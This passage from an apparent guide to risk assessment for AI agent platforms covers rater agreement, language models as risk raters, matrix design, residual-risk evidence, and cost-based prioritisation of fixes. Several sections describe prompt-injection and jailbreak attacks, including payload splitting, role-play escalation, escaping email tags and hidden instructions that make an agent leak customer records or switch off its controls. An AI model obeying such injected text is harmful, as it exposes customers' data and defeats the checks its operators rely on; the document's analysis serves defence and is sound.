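Professionals differ even more when they give a single overall score. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) asked 50 people who work in security or IT to rate 18 scenarios from 0 (low risk) to 10 (high risk). Each scenario was a business partner's answer to a security question, such as whether it keeps an inventory of its software. The average rating was 3.60, and the standard deviation, a measure of how far ratings typically fall from the average, was 2.44, so ratings of 1.2 and 6.0 for the same scenario would not have been unusual. Senior and specialist staff gave higher ratings than the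 others (3.87 compared with 3.12), but ratings varied equally within the two groups, with a standard deviation of 2.41 in each.

### Anchoring the levels

Two people can have the same probability in mind and still disagree about whether a word such as "likely" describes it. They can also use the same words for different probabilities. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that intelligence analysts used "serious possibility" for odds ranging from 80/20 to 20/80. If Moderate means a 5% to 50% chance of a theft in a year, a 20% chance is Moderate and an 80% chance is High, yet the analysts at those two extremes would both have written "serious possibility".

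Anchoring means tying each level to a number or a worked example. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how closely three security annotators agreed before and after anchoring, using weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On one scale, kappa rose from 0.22–0.41 to 0.53–0.65. The annotators were labelling material about web attacks, not rating risks. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because they labelled the same material twice and there was no comparison group.

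Aviv and colleagues tested a detailed scoring guide on threats to shopping agents that make payments. One rater had scored the threats with a formula that averages a CVSS score with a score for ten agent-specific factors, such as autonomy and use of memory. After practising on two examples, eight other people scored 25 of the threats between them. They answered the underlying questions, and the researchers calculated the levels from their answers. These levels matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 ratings, or 92.5%.

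This is the best available evidence that people can score agent threats consistently, but it has two limits. Everyone received the same description of each threat and its setting, so the test left out disagreements about how the system works. Two raters could also disagree about several agent-specific factors and still get the same level, because in the formula a one-step change in one factor moves the final score by about 0.24 points, while the Medium level runs from 4.0 to 6.9.

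High agreement can also mean that a scale barely separates the threats. Suppose two raters each label 18 of 20 threats High and two Medium, but choose different threats as Medium. They agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%. If they had handed out the same labels at random, they would have agreed on 82% on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). In its simplest form, kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

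Chance-corrected agreement here is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. A team that reports its raters' agreement should also report how many threats fell in each level.

### Ratings by language models

A team could use a language model as an extra rater. Pinto and colleagues gave their 18 scenarios to five models from 2025 and averaged each model's scores over five separate runs. The correlation in the table measures how closely a model's scores rose and fell with the human averages, where 1 is a perfect match.

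| Rater | Average score | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| 50 professionals | 3.60 | – |
| ChatGPT 5 | 2.92 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.87 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.73 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.69 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.50 | 0.71 |

The models ordered the scenarios much as people did but gave lower scores. Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, but the scenarios have no known correct scores, so the people may have overestimated it. Either way, a 3 from a model does not mean the same as a 3 from a person, so a team should not mix the two in one ranking. Pinto and colleagues describe the repeated runs as consistent but publish only the averages, so readers can't tell how much the scores varied between runs.

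Other researchers have had a model play a panel of experts and estimate probabilities. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the simulated experts' estimates for a ransomware scenario were within 6% of the human experts' on average and always within 15%. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) found a wider gap in one case, where model panels estimated 51% to 61% and human panels 30% to 39%. A category boundary at 50% would put those estimates in different levels.

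The simulated experts in the ransomware study also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. This may reflect a lack of variety among the simulated experts, so a team shouldn't count five personas of one model as five independent raters.

Close scores don't guarantee a similar ranking either. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* also compared a model's scores for other models' answers with those of two human experts. The model's total score was within one point of the experts' average for 94.3% of the answers, but the correlation between their rankings was only 0.32.

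Models can also fail to apply the scoring rules. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), a model without special training wrote a severity label that matched its own numerical score only 37% of the time. When the severity was taken from its answers to the CVSS questions instead, the share of correct levels rose from 20.8% to 43.5%. A team that uses a model should therefore ask it for the separate inputs and use ordinary software to look up the level. The quality of those inputs still varies. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models on more than 31,000 published flaws and found that performance depended on both the model and the CVSS question.

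None of these studies asked models to rate the likelihood and impact of threats to an agent platform.

### How well readers understand a matrix

Sutherland and colleagues ran two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. In both, participants saw one or two flood risks on a scale with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. Each likelihood level covered probabilities about five times as high as those in the level below.

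The first experiment had 1,426 participants, who saw a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph. They answered 8 basic questions, such as how likely risk A was, and 18 harder ones that compared risks, such as which of two risks a council had reduced more.

| Format | Basic questions (out of 8) | Comparison questions (out of 18) |
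|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 6.80 | 7.60 |
| Square cells | 6.71 | 7.20 |
| Growing cells | 6.82 | 7.75 |
| Text | 6.48 | 7.21 |

Participants could read the matrix but struggled to use it to compare risks. On the comparison questions, the standard matrix had no significant advantage over a paragraph of text. Only the matrix with growing cells did, and the gain was small, about half a question.

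The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels on the levels. Some people saw 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The explanation of each level was either in a separate key or built into the matrix or text. The table gives the average number of comparison questions answered correctly, again out of 18.

| Labels and explanation | Standard matrix | Growing cells | Text |
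|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5, built in | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625, separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625, built in | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

The labels mattered far more than the format. People who saw geometric labels, which grow by the same factor at each step, averaged 10.39 correct answers, compared with 7.61 for the others. People given text with geometric labels did better than those given any matrix labelled 1 to 5. Both groups had been told that each level was five times as large as the one below, so the labels mainly reminded them of something they already knew. The benefit remained when Sutherland and colleagues left out the questions people could answer by reading the labels, which asked how many times more likely one risk was than another.

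A team can copy this only if its levels grow by a constant factor. STRIDE-AI defines its levels in words, so labelling them 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 would suggest ratios that nobody has established. Even with the best format, people got about seven of the 18 comparisons wrong, so a team should write out any comparison that a decision depends on.

The participants were members of the public looking at one or two flood risks, while a threat model may list dozens of threats for security staff. Participants who had used risk matrices before did comparatively well with the standard matrix. Geometric labels may well help security teams too, but these experiments did not test that.

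### The pull of colour

Many risk matrices have coloured cells, often from green for low risk to red for high. In *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the University of Cambridge's Winton Centre, Sutherland and Protopopescu report that colour biased people towards moving a risk into a cell of a different colour. People who were good with numbers showed this bias most often. Sutherland and Protopopescu recommend avoiding colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade. They cite *Do coloured cells in risk matrices affect decision making and risk perception?* as the underlying study but don't give the size of the effect.

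On the STRIDE-AI grid, such a bias could be expensive. Suppose likelihood levels 5, 4 and 3 stand for yearly probabilities of 50%, 10% and 2%. Suppose also that two threats would each cost $100,000, which counts as impact 5. One control would lower the first threat from likelihood 5 to 4, and another control at the same price would lower the second from 4 to 3.

| Change in likelihood | Change in level | Reduction in expected yearly loss |
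|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | Stays Critical | $40,000 |
| 4 to 3 | Critical to High | $8,000 |

Only the less valuable control changes the colour. A team that keeps the colours can reduce the temptation to choose that control by showing the estimated probability and loss before and after each one.

### Checks a team can run

A team can start by having at least two people rate each threat separately, with a reason for each rating. For example, three people might rate the likelihood that a customer steals the booking agent's records by email:

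| Rater | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | Low | The sandbox stops the agent from sending data out |
| B | Moderate | About 5 malicious emails a year, so a 12% chance |
| C | High | About 50 malicious emails a year, so a 72% chance |

Averaging the ratings would give Moderate and hide two problems. Rater A made a factual mistake, because the message tool runs outside the sandbox. The team can correct this by checking the configuration. Raters B and C disagree only about the number of malicious emails, so the team should record both levels and start counting the emails.

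A few months later, the same people can rate a sample of the threats again without seeing their earlier answers. They should use the original description and system settings, since otherwise a changed rating might reflect a real change in the risk. If many ratings change, some up and some down, the level definitions probably need revising.

The evidence for these checks varies.

| Check | Evidence |
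|---|---|
| Tie levels to numbers or examples | Agreement rose among three annotators, without a comparison group |
| Use geometric labels where the scale is geometric | A randomised experiment with 1,273 members of the public |
| Avoid colour, or show the numbers beside it | Winton Centre studies support avoiding colour; showing the numbers is untested |
| Rate separately before discussion | Needed to measure agreement, but not tested here against rating as a group |
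| Record the range and the reasons | Reasons can expose missing facts and unclear definitions, but nobody measured the effect on later ratings |
| Rate a sample again later | 43% of repeated CVSS ratings changed level, so the check can find inconsistency; whether it reduces it is unknown |

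## Justifying the rating of the risk that remains

Once a team has chosen its controls, it rates each threat again and reports the new level as the residual risk. The decision to launch a platform can depend on that level. To justify the level, the team has to show that each control works and that it interrupts the attack the rating is based on.

### What a justified rating records

The table gives an invented record for one threat after a change to the booking agent's database login. The threat is the theft of other customers' records by email.

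| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Control | While handling a support email, the agent uses a login that can read only the sender's records. Ordinary code in the gateway picks the customer from the sender's address. |
| Step of the attack it blocks | Reading other customers' records. Hidden text can still steer the agent. |
| Evidence that it works | The permissions in the running database, and 300 test emails that obtained nobody else's records |
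| What it leaves open | An attacker who forges a customer's address can get that customer's records. A workspace file still holds a password for the whole database. |
| Date and versions | 1 December 2026, with the versions of the model and OpenClaw |
| Who accepts the remaining risk | The developer, as owner of the business |
| What would reopen the decision | A new model or tool, a change to the database permissions, or a query for the wrong customer in the logs |

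In this example, the developer shouldn't lower the rating yet. The agent can open the workspace file while sandboxing is off, so hidden text could lead it to use the wider password. The 300 clean tests wouldn't reveal this if none of the test emails mentioned the file.

The evidence a team needs depends on the control. A database permission works the same way every time, so the team can check it by reading the setting and trying a few forbidden queries. A filter for hidden instructions may catch one wording and miss another, so the team needs to test many varied attacks to measure how well it works.

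Agentic Threat Modeling's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, an online guide based on the MAESTRO layers, has the team treat each control as planned if nobody has access to the source code to check it, unless the vendor or an outside auditor provides evidence that the control exists. Planned controls count for less in the residual rating than working ones.

### STRIDE-AI's case study

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their controls before lowering a rating. Their chatbot, which used the small open model Llama 3 8B, answered questions about a fictional company's products and took in customers' emails. They wrote 50 attack prompts, ten for each of five types of attack, and ran each prompt three times. An attack succeeded if the chatbot left its intended role, revealed its standing instructions or produced prohibited content. Two reviewers judged the responses independently and settled disagreements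 by consensus.

They then added two controls. One stripped markup from retrieved documents, and the other wrapped retrieved emails in tags that marked them as email.

| Type of attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | 70% | 10% |
| Payload splitting (instructions scattered through a text) | 90% | 20% |
| Context manipulation | 80% | 15% |
| Role-play escalation | 85% | 20% |
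| Indirect injection through retrieved documents | 75% | 10% |
| Overall | 80% | 15% |

The success rate fell so much that chance is unlikely to explain it. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz lowered the likelihood from 4 to 2 and left the impact at 5, so the score fell from 4 × 5 = 20 (Critical) to 2 × 5 = 10 (Medium).

The test results don't support that change, because STRIDE-AI assigns likelihood according to the resources, tools and expertise an attacker needs. Someone who sends the same prompts after the change needs the same tools and expertise as before.

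Lowering the success rate from 80% to 15% adds little work for the attacker. If tries were independent, the average number needed would rise from 1.25 to 6.7, which means sending five or six more emails. The scale also describes only levels 1 and 5, so nothing in it supports equating a 15% success rate with level 2. At level 3 the residual risk would be High, and at level 4 it would still be Critical.

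The impact rating has a similar problem. In the example attack, the chatbot said it had made a customer an administrator and printed a list of users with passwords. That fits an impact of 5, but the test also counted much milder failures, such as the chatbot leaving its intended role. The rate of catastrophic failures could therefore be well below 15%. A team should count only the kind of failure it rated, or at least report each kind separately.

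It is also unclear why all the rates fell. Both controls act on retrieved text, yet the rate for direct jailbreaks, which don't depend on it, fell from 70% to 10%. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz don't explain this. They may have changed other wording in the chatbot's instructions. If so, a team that copied only the two controls might get a different result.

The reported method also doesn't include an attacker who adapts to the new defence, although earlier sections showed that adaptation can raise success rates sharply. An attacker who knew about the tags could write an email that appears to close them and then continues with instructions. OpenClaw lists this kind of escape as a separate threat. OpenClaw wraps outside content in tags and adds a security notice, but still rates the residual risk of indirect injection as High because the model may ignore the wrapper.

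### What the number of tests can support

If tries were independent, an attacker with a 15% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in ten tries about 80% of the time:

1 − 0.85^10 = 0.80

If each try were independent, ten emails after the change would have about the same chance of at least one success as a single email before it. Real tries aren't independent, so the true chance could be lower, but cutting the success rate per email from 80% to 15% may still give little protection against someone who keeps trying.

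The 15% is itself an estimate from a limited number of tests. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. One common version, the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of independent tests and *z* is 1.96. The difficulty is deciding what *n* should be. Three runs of one prompt may tend to succeed or fail together, and then they provide less information than three different prompts.

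| Independent unit | *n* | 95% interval for the success rate | Chance of success in ten independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run | 150 | 10% to 22% | 65% to 92% |
| Each prompt | 50 | 8% to 27% | 57% to 96% |

The interval is even wider for a single type of attack. The example email used payload splitting, which succeeded 20% of the time after the change. If each of the ten payload-splitting prompts counts as one observation, the interval runs from about 6% to 51%.

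Teams should publish counts for each prompt as well as percentages. The published percentages must have been rounded, since 15% of 150 runs is 22.5. They also don't show whether most prompts worked occasionally or a few worked every time. If seven of the 50 prompts always worked, an attacker who found one of them could use it repeatedly.

If *n* independent tests produce no successes, the true success rate *p* could still be above zero, with a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/*n*. This bound comes from setting the chance of seeing no successes, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equal to 5% and solving for *p*.

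| Independent tests without a success | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single success raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

The developer can compare this bound with the level definitions. Suppose Low means less than a 5% chance of a theft in a year with 20 malicious emails. The success rate per email would have to be below about 0.26%, and the developer would need roughly 1,170 clean tests to show this. The 300 clean tests in the example record are consistent with a rate of up to 1% per email, or about 18% a year, which is Moderate. To justify a Low rating with 300 tests, the developer would also need to rely on the database permissions.

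All these calculations assume that the test attacks resemble the real ones. Running one old prompt 3,000 times would provide almost no evidence about a new one.

### Whether another route stays open

Van hamme and colleagues analyse controls by tracing each route through an attack tree. They report no tests of the controls, but their method can show that a working control leaves the risk unchanged. The table gives their ratings for three scenarios on the booking platform.

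| Scenario | Source | Controls | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer records | Malicious customer | Sandbox without network access | 9 | 9 |
| Theft of customer records | Malicious customer | Sandbox, list of approved recipients, cleaning of links in replies | 9 | 3 |
| Heavy query stops bookings and payments | Competitor | Time limit and cost check for queries, limit on connections | 9 | 3 |
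| Mistaken changes to bookings | Accident | Read-only database login | 6 | 3 |

The sandbox alone doesn't stop data from leaving through email and Telegram replies, which the other two controls are meant to cover. But the rating of 3 depends on who is on the approved list. The attacker is a customer, and the agent's job includes answering customers. The agent can't answer support mail if the list excludes customers, but if it includes everyone who writes to the support address, the agent could send the stolen records to the attacker as an ordinary reply. Van hamme and colleagues don't say which they mean. A login limited to the sender's own records would avoid this problem, because the reply could then contain little worth stealing.

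The browser also needs checking. Like the message tool, it runs outside the sandbox, and an agent that can open any web address can put data in the address. As Van hamme and colleagues describe them, neither of the added controls covers pages the agent opens itself.

The lower ratings also depend on the attacker's skill, because the paper's lookup tables keep an easy attack at Moderate even when a control gives it a low chance of success. A High-impact scenario would then score 6. For the competitor, who has moderate capability, the heavy query would reach Low only if it required high skill, which is hard to accept for a single short database command.

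The read-only login makes the accidental cancellation impossible if the agent has no other login. But it also prevents the agent from doing what the developer asked, which was to cancel the unpaid bookings. Van hamme and colleagues suggest another control that would still allow this, in which the database holds each change until a person confirms it. The protection then depends on that person noticing a missing condition in the command, so the rating of the remaining risk needs different evidence.

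Every successful control in the table leaves a rating of 3 because the matrix has no lower rating for a High impact. Eight of the platform's nine scenarios have a High impact, so reducing their likelihood cannot bring them below Moderate. A team could cut the yearly chance of a theft from 4% to one in a million without changing the rating. By contrast, the STRIDE-AI grid allows a catastrophic threat to fall to Low.

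Either matrix can mislead the person who accepts the risk. In the three-by-three matrix, Moderate may be the lowest rating a scenario can get, so a policy of accepting only Low risks would reject eight scenarios however good their controls were. A risk rated Low in the five-by-five matrix can still have a catastrophic impact. Writing the likelihood and impact beside the rating avoids both misunderstandings.

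### OpenClaw's two sets of ratings

OpenClaw's February draft gives three of the 13 threats in its matrix a residual risk above their matrix level. The table includes the draft's reasons.

| Threat | Level in the matrix | Residual risk | Reason given for the residual rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised commands | High | Critical | Commands run on the user's machine without a sandbox |
| Evading the checks on new skills | Medium | High | Simple text patterns are easy to get around |
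| Poisoned skill update | Medium | High | Automatic updates may install malicious versions |

Nothing in the matrix shows whether its levels include the effect of controls, so a reader can't tell the reason for these differences. Each rating should come with a list of the controls and settings it depends on.

A residual risk rating that matches the threat's level in the matrix isn't evidence that a control works. OpenClaw lists no controls against resource exhaustion, in which an attacker floods the agent with messages or resource-intensive tasks. It rates the residual risk of this threat High, the same as the level in the matrix, which is correct because inherent and residual risk are identical when there are no controls.

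The reasons in the last column are short but useful, because they show what remains open. The draft gives more detail about the text patterns, which covered a skill's name, summary, other descriptive data and file paths, but not its code. A harmless description was therefore enough to get malicious code past them. A reader can check a statement like that, unlike "moderation in place".

The residual ratings lack test evidence. The draft rates the effectiveness of the text patterns as low and that of the minimum age for publishers' accounts as medium, but it doesn't report how many malicious skills either one stopped.

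### Controls that fail together

Suppose a team has two filters for hidden instructions, and each misses 100 of 1,000 test attacks. Multiplying the two miss rates gives 10% × 10% = 1%, so the team might expect ten attacks to get past both. That is correct only if the filters fail independently. The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

If filter B misses 60 of the 100 attacks that got past filter A, the number that get through is six times the number calculated by multiplication. If both filters miss exactly the same attacks, all 100 get through.

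Filters often share weaknesses. Two filters may rely on the same model, or both may miss instructions in an uncommon language. An adaptive attacker makes this worse by searching for text that passes both. The team should therefore test the filters together, as Anthropic did when it ran the same coding attacks on Fable 5.1 with and without its probes. The most useful tests use attacks developed against the whole set of filters.

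Multiplication is also wrong when controls guard different routes. Suppose the recipient list and the link cleaning each have a 5% chance of being switched off or set up incorrectly, and fail independently. If both protected the same route, it would be open 0.25% of the time. But one protects email and the other Telegram replies, so a failure of either leaves a route open. The chance that at least one has failed is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

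A single cause could also make both controls fail. Van hamme and colleagues list weakened security settings as a separate scenario and rate its impact High. If the agent can edit the file that holds the settings for both controls, one hidden instruction could switch both off. The team should store those settings where the agent can't write, then check this by trying to change them through the agent.

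### What standards and the EU's AI Act require

NIST's *Special Publication 800-30*, the 2012 guide on which MATRA draws, lets assessors count planned controls when they rate both likelihood and impact. The resulting rating may not meet the NIST glossary's definitions of residual risk, which leave out planned controls. A team can avoid this mismatch by giving two ratings, one for the controls running today and another for the planned system.

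The guide's list of contents for a risk assessment report covers much of the record described above, including the date, how long the assessment is valid, the reasons for decisions, the uncertainties and the supporting evidence. NIST also warns that a control shared by several systems can become a single point of failure, and mentions dependencies among controls as something to examine when choosing a response.

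ISO/IEC 27005 (*Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, 2022) is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size. It has separate clauses on criteria for accepting risk, approval by risk owners, acceptance of residual risks, and monitoring. According to PECB's *ISO/IEC 27005:2022 main changes and implications*, the 2022 edition dropped risk acceptance as a separate stage of the process and added the clause on accepting residual risk. Acceptance is now part of choosing and approving the controls.

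*Article 9* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for the risks they can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. They must also consider how the measures required by the Act interact.

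Judging the overall risk requires considering the threats together, because someone might accept each threat on its own but not the combined risk. If a platform has 20 independent threats, each with a 2% chance per year of causing a severe loss, the chance of at least one such loss in a year is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. NIST likewise says that several moderate risks can add up to a higher level of risk.

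Article 9 also requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A provider might decide in advance to accept a control only if the upper bound on the attack success rate is below 5%. It would then need about 60 independent tests with no successful attacks, or about 95 with one. STRIDE-AI's chatbot would fail, since even its measured rate was 15%. Setting the threshold first prevents a team from seeing 15% and then deciding that it is good enough. The Act sets no number, so a provider could still choose a lenient threshold.

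These duties don't apply yet because an amendment postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products or serving as their safety components. Many agent platforms will fall outside the high-risk category, but their teams can use the same tests of acceptability.

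### Accepting the risk and reopening the decision

After a residual risk is rated, someone still has to decide whether to accept it. In American federal agencies, a senior official with the authority to take responsibility for the system formally makes that decision. Agentic Threat Modeling asks for a named owner for every accepted or deferred risk and says owners should include business as well as technical staff. The owner's record should include a business reason for accepting the risk and any controls that partly make up for the gap.

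On the booking platform, the developer would rate the risk, benefit from the agent and accept the remaining risk. The customers whose records could leak have no part in the decision. The developer can reasonably accept the risk of paying for a mistaken refund, but has a weaker claim to accept the risk of a leak on the customers' behalf. An outside reviewer would help, and so would telling customers that an AI agent reads their messages and can look up their bookings.

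None of the three published threat models examined here names a person who accepts the remaining risk. This is understandable in the two research papers, because their businesses are fictional. The OpenClaw project can rate its software, but each user decides whether to run it, and tools and data differ between users. A user who adopts the project's residual rating should check that the settings it was based on match their own.

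Acceptance should also have an end date. NIST gives the example of a decision that relies on a substitute control and holds only until the next release of the product that provides it. Agentic Threat Modeling suggests reviewing Critical residual risks monthly, High ones quarterly, Medium ones twice a year and Low ones annually, with an immediate review when the threats change.

Scheduled reviews alone are too infrequent to keep up with changes to the model inside an agent. At the pace of Anthropic's recent releases, two new models could come out between reviews of a Medium risk that is reviewed twice a year. The team should therefore reconsider its acceptance of a risk whenever an event reopens the likelihood rating, such as a new model or tool, and also when permissions widen or a control fails. The team can also set a trigger for each assumption in the rating. If the developer assumed 20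 malicious emails a year and ten arrive in a single month, the team should revisit the decision even if none of them succeeded.

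## Deciding what to fix first

Sometimes it is better to fix a lesser risk before the most serious one. The only available fix for the most serious risk may be expensive or remove little of it, while a cheap fix may remove nearly all of the lesser risk. A team therefore needs to know what each fix costs and how much risk it removes, as well as how large each risk is.

### The value of a fix

The yearly saving from a fix is the expected loss multiplied by the share of that loss the fix removes. Suppose a company has ten days of engineering time and three threats to its agent platform.

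| Threat | Level | Expected yearly loss | Days needed | Share removed | Saving | Saving per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | $500,000 | 10 | 40% | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| B | Medium | $150,000 | 5 | 90% | $135,000 | $27,000 |
| C | Medium | $150,000 | 5 | 90% | $135,000 | $27,000 |

A team that fixes threats in the order the matrix ranks them spends all ten days on threat A and saves $200,000. Fixing B and C instead takes the same time and saves $270,000. The matrix ranks the risks correctly here, but following that ranking produces the worse plan. Fixing A would be better only if it removed more than 54% of the loss.

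Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, simulated this kind of choice. Prioritizing risks by size sometimes achieved as little as 60% of the risk reduction possible for the same money. Prioritizing by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98% to 100%, except with the smallest budgets. The simulated risks were independent and the fixes did not interact, so real results could be worse for either method.

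Ranking fixes by saving per day can mislead a team with a small budget, because it usually can't do part of a fix. Suppose a fourth fix takes six days and saves $180,000, or $30,000 a day. It ranks first but leaves only four days, too few for any other fix, so the company would save $180,000 instead of $270,000. If the list of fixes is short, the team can avoid this by adding up the days and savings for each possible combination.

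The drawbacks of a fix also include whatever the agent can no longer do. Removing the booking agent's email plug-in takes minutes, but if the developer then spends half an hour a day answering support mail, that adds about 180 hours of work a year.

### Controls that serve several threats

OpenClaw lists the threats each recommended control addresses. Running skills in a sandbox addresses malicious skills and credential harvesting, two of the project's three P0 threats. Checking the agent's output before sensitive actions addresses direct and indirect prompt injection. The list doesn't estimate how much work each control would take or how much it would reduce risk, so readers can't use it to tell which control is the best use of the project's time.

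To compare fixes, a team has to add up what each one saves across all threats, counting each loss once. Suppose sandboxing takes eight days and saves $100,000 on each of two threats, malicious skills and credential harvesting, while another eight-day fix saves $150,000 on a single threat. Comparing the fixes one threat at a time puts sandboxing second, although its savings add up to $200,000. But the attacker harvests the credentials through a malicious skill, so the two entries may include the same loss. If they overlap completely, sandboxing saves only $100,000 and the other fix is better.

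Fixes can overlap, so the team should recalculate the savings after each choice. A control that removes 90% of a $150,000 loss saves $135,000. A second control that also removes 90% would save the same amount on its own, but if added after the first it saves only $13,500, because only $15,000 of the loss remains.

Uncertainty about whether the fixes will work can also be shared. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, shows that working down a priority list fails to give the greatest benefit when the fixes have uncertain but correlated effects. For example, a team might be able to afford two of these three fixes:

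| Fix | If the detector works (50% chance) | If attackers defeat it (50% chance) | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on email, using the detector | $280,000 | $0 | $140,000 |
| Filter on web pages, using the same detector | $280,000 | $0 | $140,000 |
| Narrower database login | $135,000 | $135,000 | $135,000 |

The two filters come first on a priority list. Together they save $280,000 on average but have an even chance of saving nothing. One filter and the narrower login save $275,000 on average and always at least $135,000. A business that couldn't survive the failure of both filters should choose the second plan.

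### Simulating the losses from one threat

All these savings depend on uncertain estimates of expected loss. Hubbard and Seiersen's book *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* proposes replacing the matrix's likelihood level with a probability, its impact level with a range of losses, and its coloured cell with a curve. The chapter *Risk Matrices, Lie Factors, Misconceptions, and Other Obstacles to Measuring Risk* says that anyone with the technical skills for a security job can do this.

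The curve, called a loss-exceedance curve, shows the chance of losing at least a given amount in a year. A team can produce one with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives invented inputs for the theft of customer records from the booking platform.

| Input | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Malicious emails in a year | 5, 20 or 50, equally likely |
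| Chance that one email causes a theft | 0.5%, 2.5% or 5%, equally likely |
| Loss from a theft | $5,000 (50% chance), $30,000 (40%) or $150,000 (10%) |

For each simulated year, the computer draws a number of emails, *n*, and a chance, *p*, that each email leads to a theft. It calculates the probability of at least one theft as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, then randomly draws whether a theft happens and, if so, how much it costs. There is at most one theft a year because the developer switches the agent off after a theft. After thousands of simulated years, the share of years with a loss of at least $30,000 gives one point on the curve.

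The results can also be calculated exactly because there are so few possible values. The last column shows the effect of a database login that can read only the sender's records, assuming it cuts the loss from any theft by 90%.

| Loss in a year | Chance now | Chance with the narrower login |
|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 37% | 37% |
| At least $5,000 | 37% | 3.7% |
| At least $30,000 | 19% | 0% |
| At least $50,000 | 3.7% | 0% |

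The expected loss falls from about $11,000 a year to $1,100. The zeros hold only if the developer first removes the wider password from the workspace.

Krisper describes comparing such a curve with the organisation's risk appetite, which is how much risk it is willing to take. A developer who would go out of business after losing $50,000 might accept up to a 1% chance of that each year. The chance is currently 3.7%, so the platform needs a fix whatever the average loss is.

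### How the answer changes with the inputs

Suppose the narrower login costs $2,500 a year to build and maintain. The table holds one input at its lowest or highest value and leaves the other two uncertain.

| Input fixed | Value | Expected loss | Saving from the login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails | 5 | $3,600 | $3,300 |
| Malicious emails | 50 | $18,300 | $16,500 |
| Chance per email | 0.5% | $3,400 | $3,000 |
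| Chance per email | 5% | $17,600 | $15,800 |
| Loss from a theft | $5,000 | $1,900 | $1,700 |
| Loss from a theft | $150,000 | $56,100 | $50,500 |

The login is worth its cost in every row except the one where a theft costs $5,000. A better estimate of the loss might therefore change the decision, but a more careful count of malicious emails alone would not. The developer should next find out what a leak would cost in fines, refunds and lost customers.

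The overall uncertainty is much greater than any single row shows. The expected loss is about $120 a year with all three inputs at their lowest values and about $138,000 with all three at their highest.

Simulation also adds random error. Zscaler's *Quantifying Loss With Monte Carlo Simulation*, the documentation for a commercial risk tool, specifies 1,000 runs. In this example, about 37 of 1,000 simulated years would have a loss of $50,000 or more, but a count from 26 to 49 would be unsurprising. More runs would reduce this error but would not make the inputs more accurate.

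A fuller model would allow any value within a range and more than one theft a year. In *Bayesian Cybersecurity Loss Forecasting*, Lefler draws the number of events from a Poisson distribution, which suits independent events over a fixed period. The loss comes from a log-normal distribution, in which most losses are moderate and a few are very large. Lefler multiplies the two draws, which gives every event in a year the same cost. If costs vary between events, this makes extremely bad years look too common, and drawing a separate loss for each event would be more accurate.

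### FAIR's breakdown of risk

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a standard way to break a risk into parts that a team can estimate. The table follows the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) and uses invented values for the booking platform.

| FAIR factor | Meaning for the email theft | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contact frequency | How often potential attackers come across the support address | 200 times a year |
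| Probability of action | Share of those contacts that lead to an attack | 10% |
| Threat event frequency | Malicious emails | 200 × 10% = 20 a year |
| Susceptibility | Chance that an email causes a theft | 2.5% |
| Loss event frequency | Thefts | 20 × 2.5% = 0.5 a year |
| Primary loss | The developer's own costs of investigation and repair | $10,000 |
| Secondary loss | Costs from the reactions of customers and regulators | $20,000 |

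An average of 0.5 thefts a year is consistent with the 40% chance of at least one theft calculated earlier, because some years would have more than one.

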